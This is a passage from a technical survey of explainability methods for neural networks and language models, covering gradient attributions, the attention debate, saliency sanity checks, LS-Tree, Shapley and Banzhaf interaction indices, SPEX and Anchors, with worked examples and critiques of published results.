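Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can explain the same function in two different ways. Consider these two networks:

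f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks f and g return the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both return 1. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives weights of 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, because g subtracts the 1 before its first ReLU and f subtracts it afterwards. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The objection that DeepLIFT explains equivalent networks differently is strong if the explanation should describe how predictions depend on inputs, but weaker if a developer wants to know how a particular network reaches its output, since f and g compute it differently.

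*Grad-CAM* (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops before it reaches the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the image the filter responded. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the calculation. For feature map Aᵏ with Z positions and class score S,

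αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

explanation = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

The weight αₖ measures how much a stronger response in map k changes the class score on average. The explanation is the weighted sum of all the maps, with negative values set to zero, so it highlights regions that support the class and leaves out evidence against it. It is as coarse as the feature maps, and its values do not add up to the prediction.

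### The dispute over attention

Camburu's thesis counts attention weights among built-in explanations, since the model computes them anyway. In a simple text classifier with attention, the network turns each word into a vector hᵢ, gives it a weight aᵢ that is never negative, and predicts from the weighted average

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

where the weights sum to 1. It is tempting to read a large aᵢ as a sign that word i was important. But in a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, hᵢ also contains information about the neighbouring words. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a word can influence the output through the network's memory as well as through attention.

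Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested the idea in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mainly with recurrent networks for tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering. They first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and found mostly weak correlations. Next they changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of each trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For each input, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found some. They argued that if a network gives the same answer when it attends to entirely different words, its original weights can't be the explanation for that answer.

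Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights invented separately for each input may be ones that no trained network would produce. They therefore trained complete second models to match the first model's predictions while attending to different words. This was harder than changing the weights one input at a time, and its success varied between datasets.

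They found that on some datasets a model with equal attention on every word was about as accurate as one with learned attention, so those datasets are of little use for testing whether attention explains anything. They also gave both the original attention weights and the deliberately different ones to a simple model that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped it more, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter for the task.

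Jain and Wallace showed that a network's prediction often does not depend on its exact attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights can still be informative. These results are compatible, and neither would justify telling a rejected loan applicant, on the basis of a word's large attention weight, that the word caused the decision. Madsen and colleagues link the literature's conflicting conclusions to differences in how researchers measured interpretability.

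### Do the explanations depend on the trained network?

Adebayo and colleagues challenged gradient methods with two tests, reasoning that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the explanations before and after. The second compares explanations from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them.

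The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU. Its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. People had liked these maps because they were sharp and showed recognisable objects.

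The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. A bird in one photograph remained visible in the maps after they randomised several blocks of the network, and the sizes of the maps' weights stayed correlated with the originals. But the signs changed, and the correlation between signed weights fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so even random gradients produce a map in which the bird is visible.

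Later work questions what failing a sanity check shows about a method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a photograph of a digit contains only the digit, so a method may highlight it for both trained and random networks. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the check on these tasks.

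Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on an occlusion test. The occlusion test replaced the highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured the drop in the prediction. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but they support their criticism of the randomisation test with two arguments that can be checked independently.

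One argument is that a method that returns pure noise gets an excellent score when the test rewards dissimilarity, because two maps of unrelated random noise are very dissimilar. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their success on the test. The other argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves some of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can, and a faithful explanation should give it no weight before or after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so its explanations should have stayed similar too.

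They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. Researchers still use it this way. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, an explainer whose maps can resemble edges, and compares its maps for a trained network with those for a fully randomised one. On 100 images, the regions selected for the two networks overlapped by an average of only 4% of their combined area. This shows that SEAMS is not purely an edge detector, but a map can depend on the trained network and still explain it poorly.

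### Results on current language models

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has many layers of attention, so it has no single set of attention weights to inspect. It also contains operations that the original LRP rules did not cover. *AttnLRP*, by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues (2024), adds rules for the attention layers so that relevance can pass through them.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose Grad-ELLM, which closely resembles Grad-CAM but uses tokens in place of image positions. For each token, Grad-ELLM multiplies the content that attention takes from it by two numbers: how well the token matches the attention layer's query, and how strongly the next-token score responds to that content. It then adds up the products, sets negative totals to zero, and combines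 the results from several layers.

Huang and Chan compared it with older methods on five datasets, including film reviews, yes/no questions and biographies. One of their scores measures how well the model's output is preserved when tokens with high weights are more likely to stay in the prompt. The other measures how much the output changes when those tokens are more likely to be removed. Higher is better for both. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

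| Method | Keeping high-weight tokens | Removing high-weight tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Masking one token at a time (Value Zeroing) | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random weights | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |

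All the methods beat random weights in tests that keep the high-weight tokens, but gradient × input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients do slightly worse than random weights in tests that remove them. Raw attention does surprisingly well given the years of criticism it has received, though that result depends partly on the test. On two smaller models, Huang and Chan also froze the attention pattern so that the model couldn't redirect attention after losing a token, and several methods then consistently beat raw attention.

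Grad-ELLM's lead of 0.004 over attention is weak evidence that it is better. For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan tried combining different numbers of layers and kept the number that did best on these same scores. Integrated gradients may also have been at a disadvantage, because Huang and Chan used only 16 points along the line to save memory. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300, and their translation network needed far more than 16.

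Speed is a clearer advantage of Grad-ELLM. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 0.32 seconds to explain one film review, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients and 45.2 seconds for masking one token at a time. The comparison did not include AttnLRP. Grad-ELLM needs the model's gradients and attention layers, so outsiders can't use it on a model that returns only text.

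## LS-Tree and interactions between words

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods give each word a single number, which can't show how the words in a phrase like "not good" affect each other. Suppose a sentiment model scores "good" alone at 0.8, "not" alone at 0 and "not good" at −0.8. "Good" has a strong effect on its own, and "not" matters only because it reverses that effect. The Shapley values are −0.8 for "not" and 0 for "good", which add up to the right total but make "good" look irrelevant. An *interaction* is a joint effect like this one, which differs from the sum of the words' separate effects.

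Shapley methods also query the model on many word combinations that nobody would read as a unit, such as "The was" and "movie very" from "The movie was very good." *LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) queries only the phrases in a grammatical parse of the sentence, and uses them to measure interactions between words as well as the words' individual weights.

### How LS-Tree works

A *parse tree* divides a sentence into phrases, and those phrases into smaller ones, down to single words. The whole sentence is the root and the words are the leaves. In the film review, "very good" and "was very good" would both be nodes.

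1. Run a parser on the sentence and list the set of words S under each node.
2. Run the target model on each set with all other words masked, and subtract the output for an empty input:

   v(S) = f(S) − f(∅)

   Here f is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen class.
3. Find one weight ψᵢ per word so that the weights under each node add up as closely as possible to that node's score. The fit minimises

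   Σ [ v(S) − Σ ψᵢ ]²

   where the outer sum runs over the nodes of the tree and the inner sum over the words in S.
4. Repeat the fit with some nodes left out, to measure how much each phrase changes the weights.

If every phrase joins at least two parts, the parse tree of a sentence with d words has at most 2d − 1 nodes. For a twenty-word review, covering every node takes at most 39 runs of the model, compared with more than a million for every subset of its words.

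The phrase "not good" has three nodes, so the fit minimises

ψ(not)² + (0.8 − ψ(good))² + (−0.8 − ψ(not) − ψ(good))²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2ψ(not) + ψ(good) = −0.8 and ψ(not) + 2ψ(good) = 0. The solution is −0.53 for "not" and 0.27 for "good". The paper's formula has no constant term, so LS-Tree would return these weights.

| Node | Model's score | Sum of weights | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
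| not | 0 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| not good | −0.8 | −0.27 | −0.53 |

The weights miss every score by 0.53, because no two numbers can reproduce all three. LS-Tree turns this misfit into an interaction score for node i:

Dᵢ = d( β̂(≥i), β̂(>i) )

Here β̂(>i) denotes the weights fitted without the nodes above i, and β̂(≥i) denotes the weights fitted without node i as well. Both fits must exclude the nodes above i because those nodes contain the same phrase. The idea comes from *Cook's distance*, which measures how much a single data point influences a regression.

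The signed version of d adds up the changes in the weights when node i enters the fit. The absolute version is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights, although the formula printed in the paper leaves out the subtraction. For "not good", the weights are 0 and 0.8 without the root, and −0.53 and 0.27 with it. Each falls by about 0.53, which gives the root a signed score of −1.07 and an absolute score of 0.75. A leaf's signed score is the model's score for that word.

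LS-Tree reports 0 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and −1.07 for their combination, which describes the model much better than the two weights do. The three scores add up to −0.27, not to the model's −0.8, so they do not divide up the prediction as Shapley values do. For a linear model, the weights below a phrase already predict its score, so every interaction is zero.

### The Banzhaf value

Chen and Jordan justify the weights with the *Banzhaf value*, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s in an article on weighted voting. Like the Shapley value, it averages the change that a feature makes when it joins a set of other features, but it gives every set equal weight:

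φᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S without feature i. It is the only value with four properties, all of which Chen and Jordan consider natural for explanations.

Under *symmetry*, two words get the same weight if either can replace the other in any set without changing the score. Under the *dummy player* property, a word that always adds its own score to a set gets that score as its weight. Under *marginal contributions*, a word that changes the score by the same amounts in two models gets the same weight in both.

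The fourth property, *2-efficiency*, distinguishes the Banzhaf value from the Shapley value. If two features merge into one, the merged feature gets the sum of their Banzhaf values. In the earlier example of the maximum of 5, 4 and 3, the 4 and the 3 have Banzhaf values of 1.25 and 0.75, and the merged feature gets 2. Their Shapley values are 1.5 and 1, but the merged feature gets 2 instead of 2.5. Unlike Shapley values, however, Banzhaf values need not add up to the prediction.

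Computing Banzhaf values requires a score for every subset of words, but a parse tree supplies only a few. Chen and Jordan's theorem is meant to close this gap. It states that only LS-Tree produces weights that meet two conditions. The weights must equal the Banzhaf values whenever all subsets have scores, and they must stay the same when someone adds a new subset whose score is the sum of its words' weights. The phrases' scores therefore determine the weights, which can be summed to score all other combinations.

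However, the theorem fails as stated. Its proof relies on the Banzhaf values being the coefficients of the best linear fit over all subsets. That fit includes a constant term, as Marichal and Mathonet (2010) explain in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, and the proof by Covert and colleagues also needs one. LS-Tree's fit has none. In "not good", every non-empty subset is a node in the tree, but the Banzhaf values are −0.8 and 0 while LS-Tree gives −0.53 and 0.27.

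LS-Tree also lacks the dummy player property. Suppose the phrase is "not good today", the tree joins "today" to "not good", and the model ignores "today". The fitted weights are −0.6 for "not", 0.2 for "good" and −0.2 for "today", so the ignored word gets a negative weight as large as the positive weight of "good". The root gets a signed interaction score of −0.33 although "today" interacts with nothing. This happens because the weights fitted to the lower nodes don't fully reproduce the score of "not good", and adding the root, which has the same score, moves them further in that direction. An interaction between two words can therefore reappear, in weaker form, in the larger phrases that contain them.

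### Comparing sentiment classifiers

Chen and Jordan applied LS-Tree to four sentiment classifiers. The simplest was a linear *bag-of-words* model, which adds up a coefficient for each word and ignores word order. The others were a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (an LSTM that reads in both directions) and BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. They used single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp.

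They first measured how far each network departs from a linear model, by correlating its LS-Tree weights with the coefficients of the bag-of-words model.

| Dataset | Average length in words | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19.7 | 0.591 | 0.580 | 0.465 |
| IMDB | 325.6 | 0.442 | 0.552 | 0.321 |
| Yelp | 136.2 | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.476 |

BERT was the least linear on all three. It was also the most accurate on SST, at 93% against 82% for the bag of words. On IMDB, however, the bag of words reached 94% and BERT 93%, so the less linear model was not always more accurate.

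A model's word weights can correlate strongly with the linear coefficients even when the model captures an interaction between words. For "Funny but perilously slight.", BERT's weights have a correlation of 0.938 with the coefficients, but its highest interaction score belongs to the node that joins "Funny" to "but perilously slight". Chen and Jordan therefore also recorded how high in the tree the top-scoring nodes lie. BERT's were the highest on average, and on Yelp the CNN's were higher than the LSTM's, a difference that was not visible in the correlations. Some of this height may come from interactions within smaller phrases, since these can reappear further up the tree.

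Another experiment tested words such as "not", "but" and "despite". If a model captures the contrast that "but" draws between two statements, the node that joins them should have a high interaction score. On SST, this node scored 2.15 times the average node for BERT, 1.69 for the CNN and 1.50 for the LSTM. Some of these words also scored highly on their own. For BERT on SST, "not" alone scored 4.38 times the average, while the node joining it to its neighbours scored only 1.71 times. Chen and Jordan suggest that this may be because "not" is more common in one class of reviews than in the other.

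On Yelp, which has far more training data, they found that the CNN and LSTM caught up with BERT. This is true of the ratios, but BERT's average node scored much higher there (0.746, against 0.161 for the CNN). Multiplying each ratio by the model's average gives the node above "not" a score of about 1.03 for BERT and 0.37 for the CNN, so the ranking depends on whether one compares ratios or absolute scores.

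They also examined three Yelp reviews containing "while" and reported that the node above it scored higher than average only where the word meant "whereas". This is true of BERT, whose ratio was 2.17 for that sense and less than 0.1 for the other two, but not of the LSTM, whose ratio was 2.16 for "whereas" and 1.76 for "during the time that".

Interaction scores can also be used to test for *overfitting*, which happens when a model learns accidents of its training data that don't carry over to new texts. Chen and Jordan noticed that the scores of an overfitted network vary more on test texts than on training texts. They compared 300 texts of each kind with a permutation test, which shuffles the two groups 50,000 times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. For the CNN, the LSTM and BERT, the p-value fell below 0.05 at about the point in training where overfitting began. Developers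 could use this test to decide when to stop training, without needing labels for the new texts. But if they repeat it after every pass through the data, they should expect some false alarms at the 0.05 level.

None of these experiments compares LS-Tree with another explainer or checks its scores against a model whose interactions are known. The results make LS-Tree a promising tool for comparing models, but they are weak evidence that it explains any one prediction faithfully.

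### Dependence on the parser

LS-Tree gets its phrases from a parser, in these experiments the Stanford constituency parser, and the choice of tree can change the weights a great deal. Suppose a model scores "not", "very" and "not very" at 0, "good" at 0.6, "very good" at 0.9 and "not very good" at −0.6. A tree that groups "very" with "good" gives "not", "very" and "good" weights of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.53. If the parser wrongly groups "not" with "very", the weights are −0.15, −0.15 and 0.15. The wrong tree makes "not" look no more important than "very", even though the model is the same. Chen and Jordan do not test how often parser errors matter, and online reviews are hard to parse because of their missing punctuation and spelling mistakes.

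Even a correct parse tree limits which interactions LS-Tree can detect. It measures interactions only between neighbouring branches of the same node, and Chen and Jordan leave out interactions between sentences. If a reviewer praises a restaurant sarcastically in the first sentence and reveals the sarcasm in the fourth, LS-Tree will not detect the link. The method also relies on grammatical structure, which tables and images lack.

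*Agglomerative contextual decomposition* (ACD), described in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018), builds its hierarchy from the model. It starts with single words, scores the effect of adding an adjacent word to each group, and keeps the additions that score within 90% of the best. It repeats this until it has used every word. The resulting groups show which words the network combines, whether or not they form grammatical phrases. ACD computes its scores by decomposing the network's layers, so it needs access to the network's internals, but the grouping procedure works with any method that can score a group of words.

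*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) criticises ACD because its score for a phrase still depends on the surrounding words. The paper's alternative measures how much the output changes when the phrase is removed, averaged over many possible surrounding words. To score "good" in "not good", for example, it replaces "not" with other words, so that the score reflects "good" itself. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) takes a third approach, building the hierarchy with an interaction measure from game theory.

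### Measuring interactions without a tree

That measure, the *Shapley interaction index*, needs no phrases. For two features i and j and a set S of other features, it calculates

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

and averages the result over all possible S. The *Banzhaf interaction index* does the same but weights every S equally. In "not good" there are no other words, so both indices equal −0.8 − 0 − 0.8 + 0 = −1.6. Together with the single-word scores of 0 and 0.8, this reproduces the model's output of −0.8 exactly. LS-Tree's −1.07 is two-thirds of the same gap, because the least-squares fit leaves the rest as a residual.

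Averaging can hide an interaction, as an example from Marichal and Mathonet shows. Suppose a model returns 1 if a review contains at least two of three words of praise, and 0 otherwise. When the third word is absent, the first two have an interaction of +1, since neither is enough without the other. When the third word is present, either of the first two is enough, and their interaction is −1. The Banzhaf interaction index, which averages these values, is 0 even though the two words interact in both cases.

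One variant, the Shapley–Taylor index, covers sets of up to k features and reduces to the Shapley values when k is 1, as Sarpong and Commey describe. Another, the Faithful Shapley Interaction index, chooses the scores that best approximate the model, with the errors weighted as in SHAP. Calculating it exactly again requires a score for every subset, according to *TT-FSI* (2026). Approximate methods that list every possible interaction also become impractical beyond about 20 features, according to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) in *SPEX*.

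### SPEX and ProxySPEX on long inputs

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids the list by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes the model's output as a sum over sets of words T:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

where S is the set of words left in place and F(T) measures the joint effect of the words in T. This is a *Fourier transform* for functions of words that are either present or masked. For "not good", only two of the four coefficients are non-zero, 0.4 for {"not"} and −0.4 for {"not", "good"}.

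To find the large coefficients, SPEX chooses masks that let it compute sums of many coefficients from the model's outputs. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. Shifting the masks flips the sign of a large coefficient in a pattern that depends on which words belong to it. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to identify those words from the pattern despite noise.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give one weight per word assign positive weights to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX handles about 1,000 features and that, on long inputs, it is up to 20% more faithful than methods without interactions. They measure faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the model's output when words are masked at random. Such masks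 usually remove about half of the words, and SHAP gives the least weight to those versions of the text, so the test puts SHAP at a disadvantage. Random masking also has the problem that led Chen and Jordan to use a parser, because a random half of a review's words rarely makes sense.

In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also explained an error by GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may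 have been responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for an input of 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number roughly tenfold by using a second regularity. When a large group of words has an important interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature from an important interaction were also among the most important interactions.

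ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and trains *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the results. These trees split on whether a word is present and don't use grammar. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough in two of the tests. On inputs that included texts of 256 to 512 words, it was around 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear fit. It still needs many queries. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, or 9,216 to 36,864 for a 512-word text.

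Both methods depend on interactions being sparse, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when they are not. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that most interactions in its experiments were close to zero.

Because ProxySPEX explains its trees, any error in the trees carries over to the explanation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which can add an estimate of the part of the model that the trees missed. It also extracts interactions from the trees faster. On 54 tabular, text, image and graph datasets, ProxySHAP generally came closer to the correct values than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, and it scaled to more than 1,000 features.

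The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, its random error can outweigh the error it removes. In tests on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, it made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations. Calculating the correct answer by brute force is feasible only for up to about 25 features. For larger tables, Thies and colleagues explained models made of decision trees, whose interactions they could calculate exactly. They acknowledge that this may favour ProxySHAP, which is built on trees, though it also did better on other kinds of model.

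## Anchors and other searches for a sufficient subset

An explanation can also capture an interaction by listing the interacting words together, without giving any of them a number. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) take this approach in *Anchors* to avoid a problem with their earlier method, LIME. LIME may give "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad." A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will misjudge how the model treats that review. Anchors instead returns the rule that the model almost always predicts a positive review when a text contains both "not" and "bad". The rule covers only texts that contain both words, so a reader knows when not to use it.

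### Precision and coverage

An *anchor* A is a set of conditions that the input x meets. For a text, each condition is the presence of a word. For a table it is a value or a range, such as a credit score of at most 649, and for an image it is the presence of a superpixel. Anchors generates perturbed versions z of the input and measures two things:

precision(A) = P( the model predicts the same class for z as for x, given that z meets A )

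coverage(A) = P( z meets A )

The rule A counts as an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Among the rules that meet this threshold, Anchors searches for the one with the highest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most cases. The rule that lists every feature of x always has a precision of 1, but it applies to almost no other inputs.

The Anchors criterion is looser than the earlier definition of a sufficient subset, m(S) = m(x). Anchors fills in the features outside the rule at random many times and allows the predicted class to change in some of those samples. It also compares only the predicted class, so a fall in the model's probability from 0.99 to 0.6 does not count as a failure.

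Precision depends on how the perturbed versions are made. In the 2018 paper, Anchors perturbs text by replacing words with others of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. In a table, it keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest from another row. In an image, it keeps the chosen superpixels and replaces the rest with a different photograph. One anchor for the prediction "beagle" consisted of parts of the dog's head and body, and the Inception network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% probability when the rest of the picture showed sky, water or a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such images are bizarre, but they show that the network could predict "beagle" without the dog's legs.

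Some anchors reveal faults in a model. When a model that answers questions about photographs replied "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the word "What". The model also answered "dog" when asked about the floor. For a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, one anchor for "re-arrested" included being male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that this model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

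### Building the rule

Anchors can't test every possible rule, so it uses a *beam search*, which keeps several partial solutions at once:

1. Start from the empty rule, which every perturbed input meets.
2. Extend each rule in the current set by one more condition, in every possible way. Drop any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions can only reduce coverage.
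3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules and keep the ten best.
4. Sample further from any of these whose precision might lie on either side of τ, until it is clear which side it is on. Record the anchor with the highest coverage.
5. Return to step 2 until no extensions are left.

For a twenty-word review, the first round has 20 candidates and each later round has at most 190. Keeping ten rules matters because a search that kept only one could not undo a bad early choice. For example, "not" may add little precision until the rule also includes "bad", and a wider beam makes the search more likely to keep "not" until then.

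Step 3 takes the most computation, because estimating a rule's precision requires running the target model on many perturbed inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull is one run of the model, with a reward of 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. They use the KL-LUCB algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013).

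To find the single best rule, KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. At every step it samples from the rule with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other rule has the highest upper confidence limit, so clearly bad rules receive few samples. It stops when the second rule's upper limit exceeds the first rule's lower limit by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. The 2018 paper uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The version that keeps ten rules works similarly.

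This guarantee covers each choice among the current candidates, not the search as a whole. The final rule meets the precision threshold with high probability, but the search may have dropped a branch that led to a shorter rule with higher coverage.

### The number of samples

Suppose 95 of 100 perturbed inputs keep the original prediction. The estimated precision is 0.95, but the true value could be well below the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple 95% interval for n samples:

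estimate ± √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

For n = 100 this is ±0.14, so the true precision could be as low as 0.81. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 takes about 4,600 samples for this one rule.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it allows for the worst case, a true precision near 0.5, where yes/no results vary most. Results vary much less when nearly all of them are the same. KL intervals take this into account through the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how poorly a probability q accounts for results that occurred with frequency p:

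d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The interval contains every q for which n × d(p, q) is at most ln(2/0.05), or about 3.69. The table compares the two.

| | Hoeffding | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval after 95 of 100 | 0.81 to 1 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Samples needed for ±0.02 around an estimate of 0.95 | about 4,600 | about 1,100 |
| Samples needed to show that precision exceeds 0.95, if 99% keep the prediction | about 1,150 | about 150 |

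The saving is largest in the last row. A rule with a precision well above 0.95 passes quickly, but one whose true precision is exactly 0.95 could take any number of samples without being accepted or rejected. KL-LUCB's intervals have to be somewhat wider than these, because the algorithm checks them repeatedly and for many rules at once. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method that used Hoeffding bounds.

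### The user study against LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course could predict a model's behaviour from explanations of it. Two of the four tasks used models that made predictions from tabular data, one about whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the other about re-arrest. In each of the other two, a model answered questions about a single photograph.

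In the table tasks, participants first looked at ten predictions without explanations and guessed the model's output for ten new cases. They then saw one explanation and guessed ten more, then saw a second explanation and guessed another ten. Anyone who saw LIME in one table task saw anchors in the other, so each result comes from about 13 people. For each photograph, participants answered 20 questions before and after an explanation. They were to guess only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know". In the table below, "correct" is the share of guesses that were right, and "answered" is the share of cases in which participants guessed.

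| Task | Explanations seen | LIME: correct | LIME: answered | Anchors: correct | Anchors: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 68.3% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Income | 2 | 89.9% | 78.5% | 87.4% | 62.3% |
| Re-arrest | 1 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Re-arrest | 2 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 95.8% | 45.4% |
| Photograph 1 | 1 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 31.9% |
| Photograph 2 | 1 | 76.3% | 54.2% | 98.9% | 27.3% |

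Participants with anchors were usually right when they guessed. Their average time per prediction ranged from 4 to 19 seconds, compared with 9 to 38 seconds with LIME. On the first photograph, people who had seen a LIME explanation did worse than people with no explanation, who got 61.5% right. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

But anchor users also guessed much less often. After one explanation in the income task, LIME users predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while anchor users predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. After two explanations, both groups were wrong in about 8% of cases, but LIME users were right in more cases (71% against 54%). The study supports using anchors when a wrong guess is worse than no guess. It doesn't show that people learn more about a model from anchors overall. The instruction to guess only when very confident also favoured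 explanations with clear limits.

Anchors usually have low coverage. In a simulation on test data, when the re-arrest model was an ensemble of 400 decision trees, one anchor applied to an average of 4.8% of cases. Ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half. Inputs near the model's decision boundary are the hardest to explain. For one man whom the income model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, and the data had only twelve features. A user learns little from such an anchor except that the prediction was near the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be preferable in such cases.

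### Anchors on models whose workings are known

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, ran Anchors on text classifiers simple enough that the right answer could be known in advance. They point out that the 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones, but the public software by default replaces each word outside the rule with the token "UNK" (unknown) with probability 1/2. A rule with k words then has a coverage of 1/2ᵏ, so the rule with the highest coverage is the shortest one.

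The proofs replace Anchors' beam search with an exhaustive search that compares all possible rules, and they assume a classifier that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. Under these conditions, the search's answer provably never includes a word the classifier ignores. The actual software sometimes includes such words.

Their most surprising result is that Anchors can drop a word from its explanation because the word is repeated. Suppose a model predicts a positive review whenever both "very" and "good" are present. For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But if the review contains "very" five times, the chance that the coin flips remove all five is only 1/32. The rule {"good"} then has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97, which passes the threshold, so Anchors leaves out "very". With four occurrences the precision is 15/16, or about 0.94, and "very" stays,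 even though the model treats both reviews the same way. With a threshold of 0.99, "very" would still disappear at the seventh occurrence. LIME does not have this problem, because it removes all copies of a word together.

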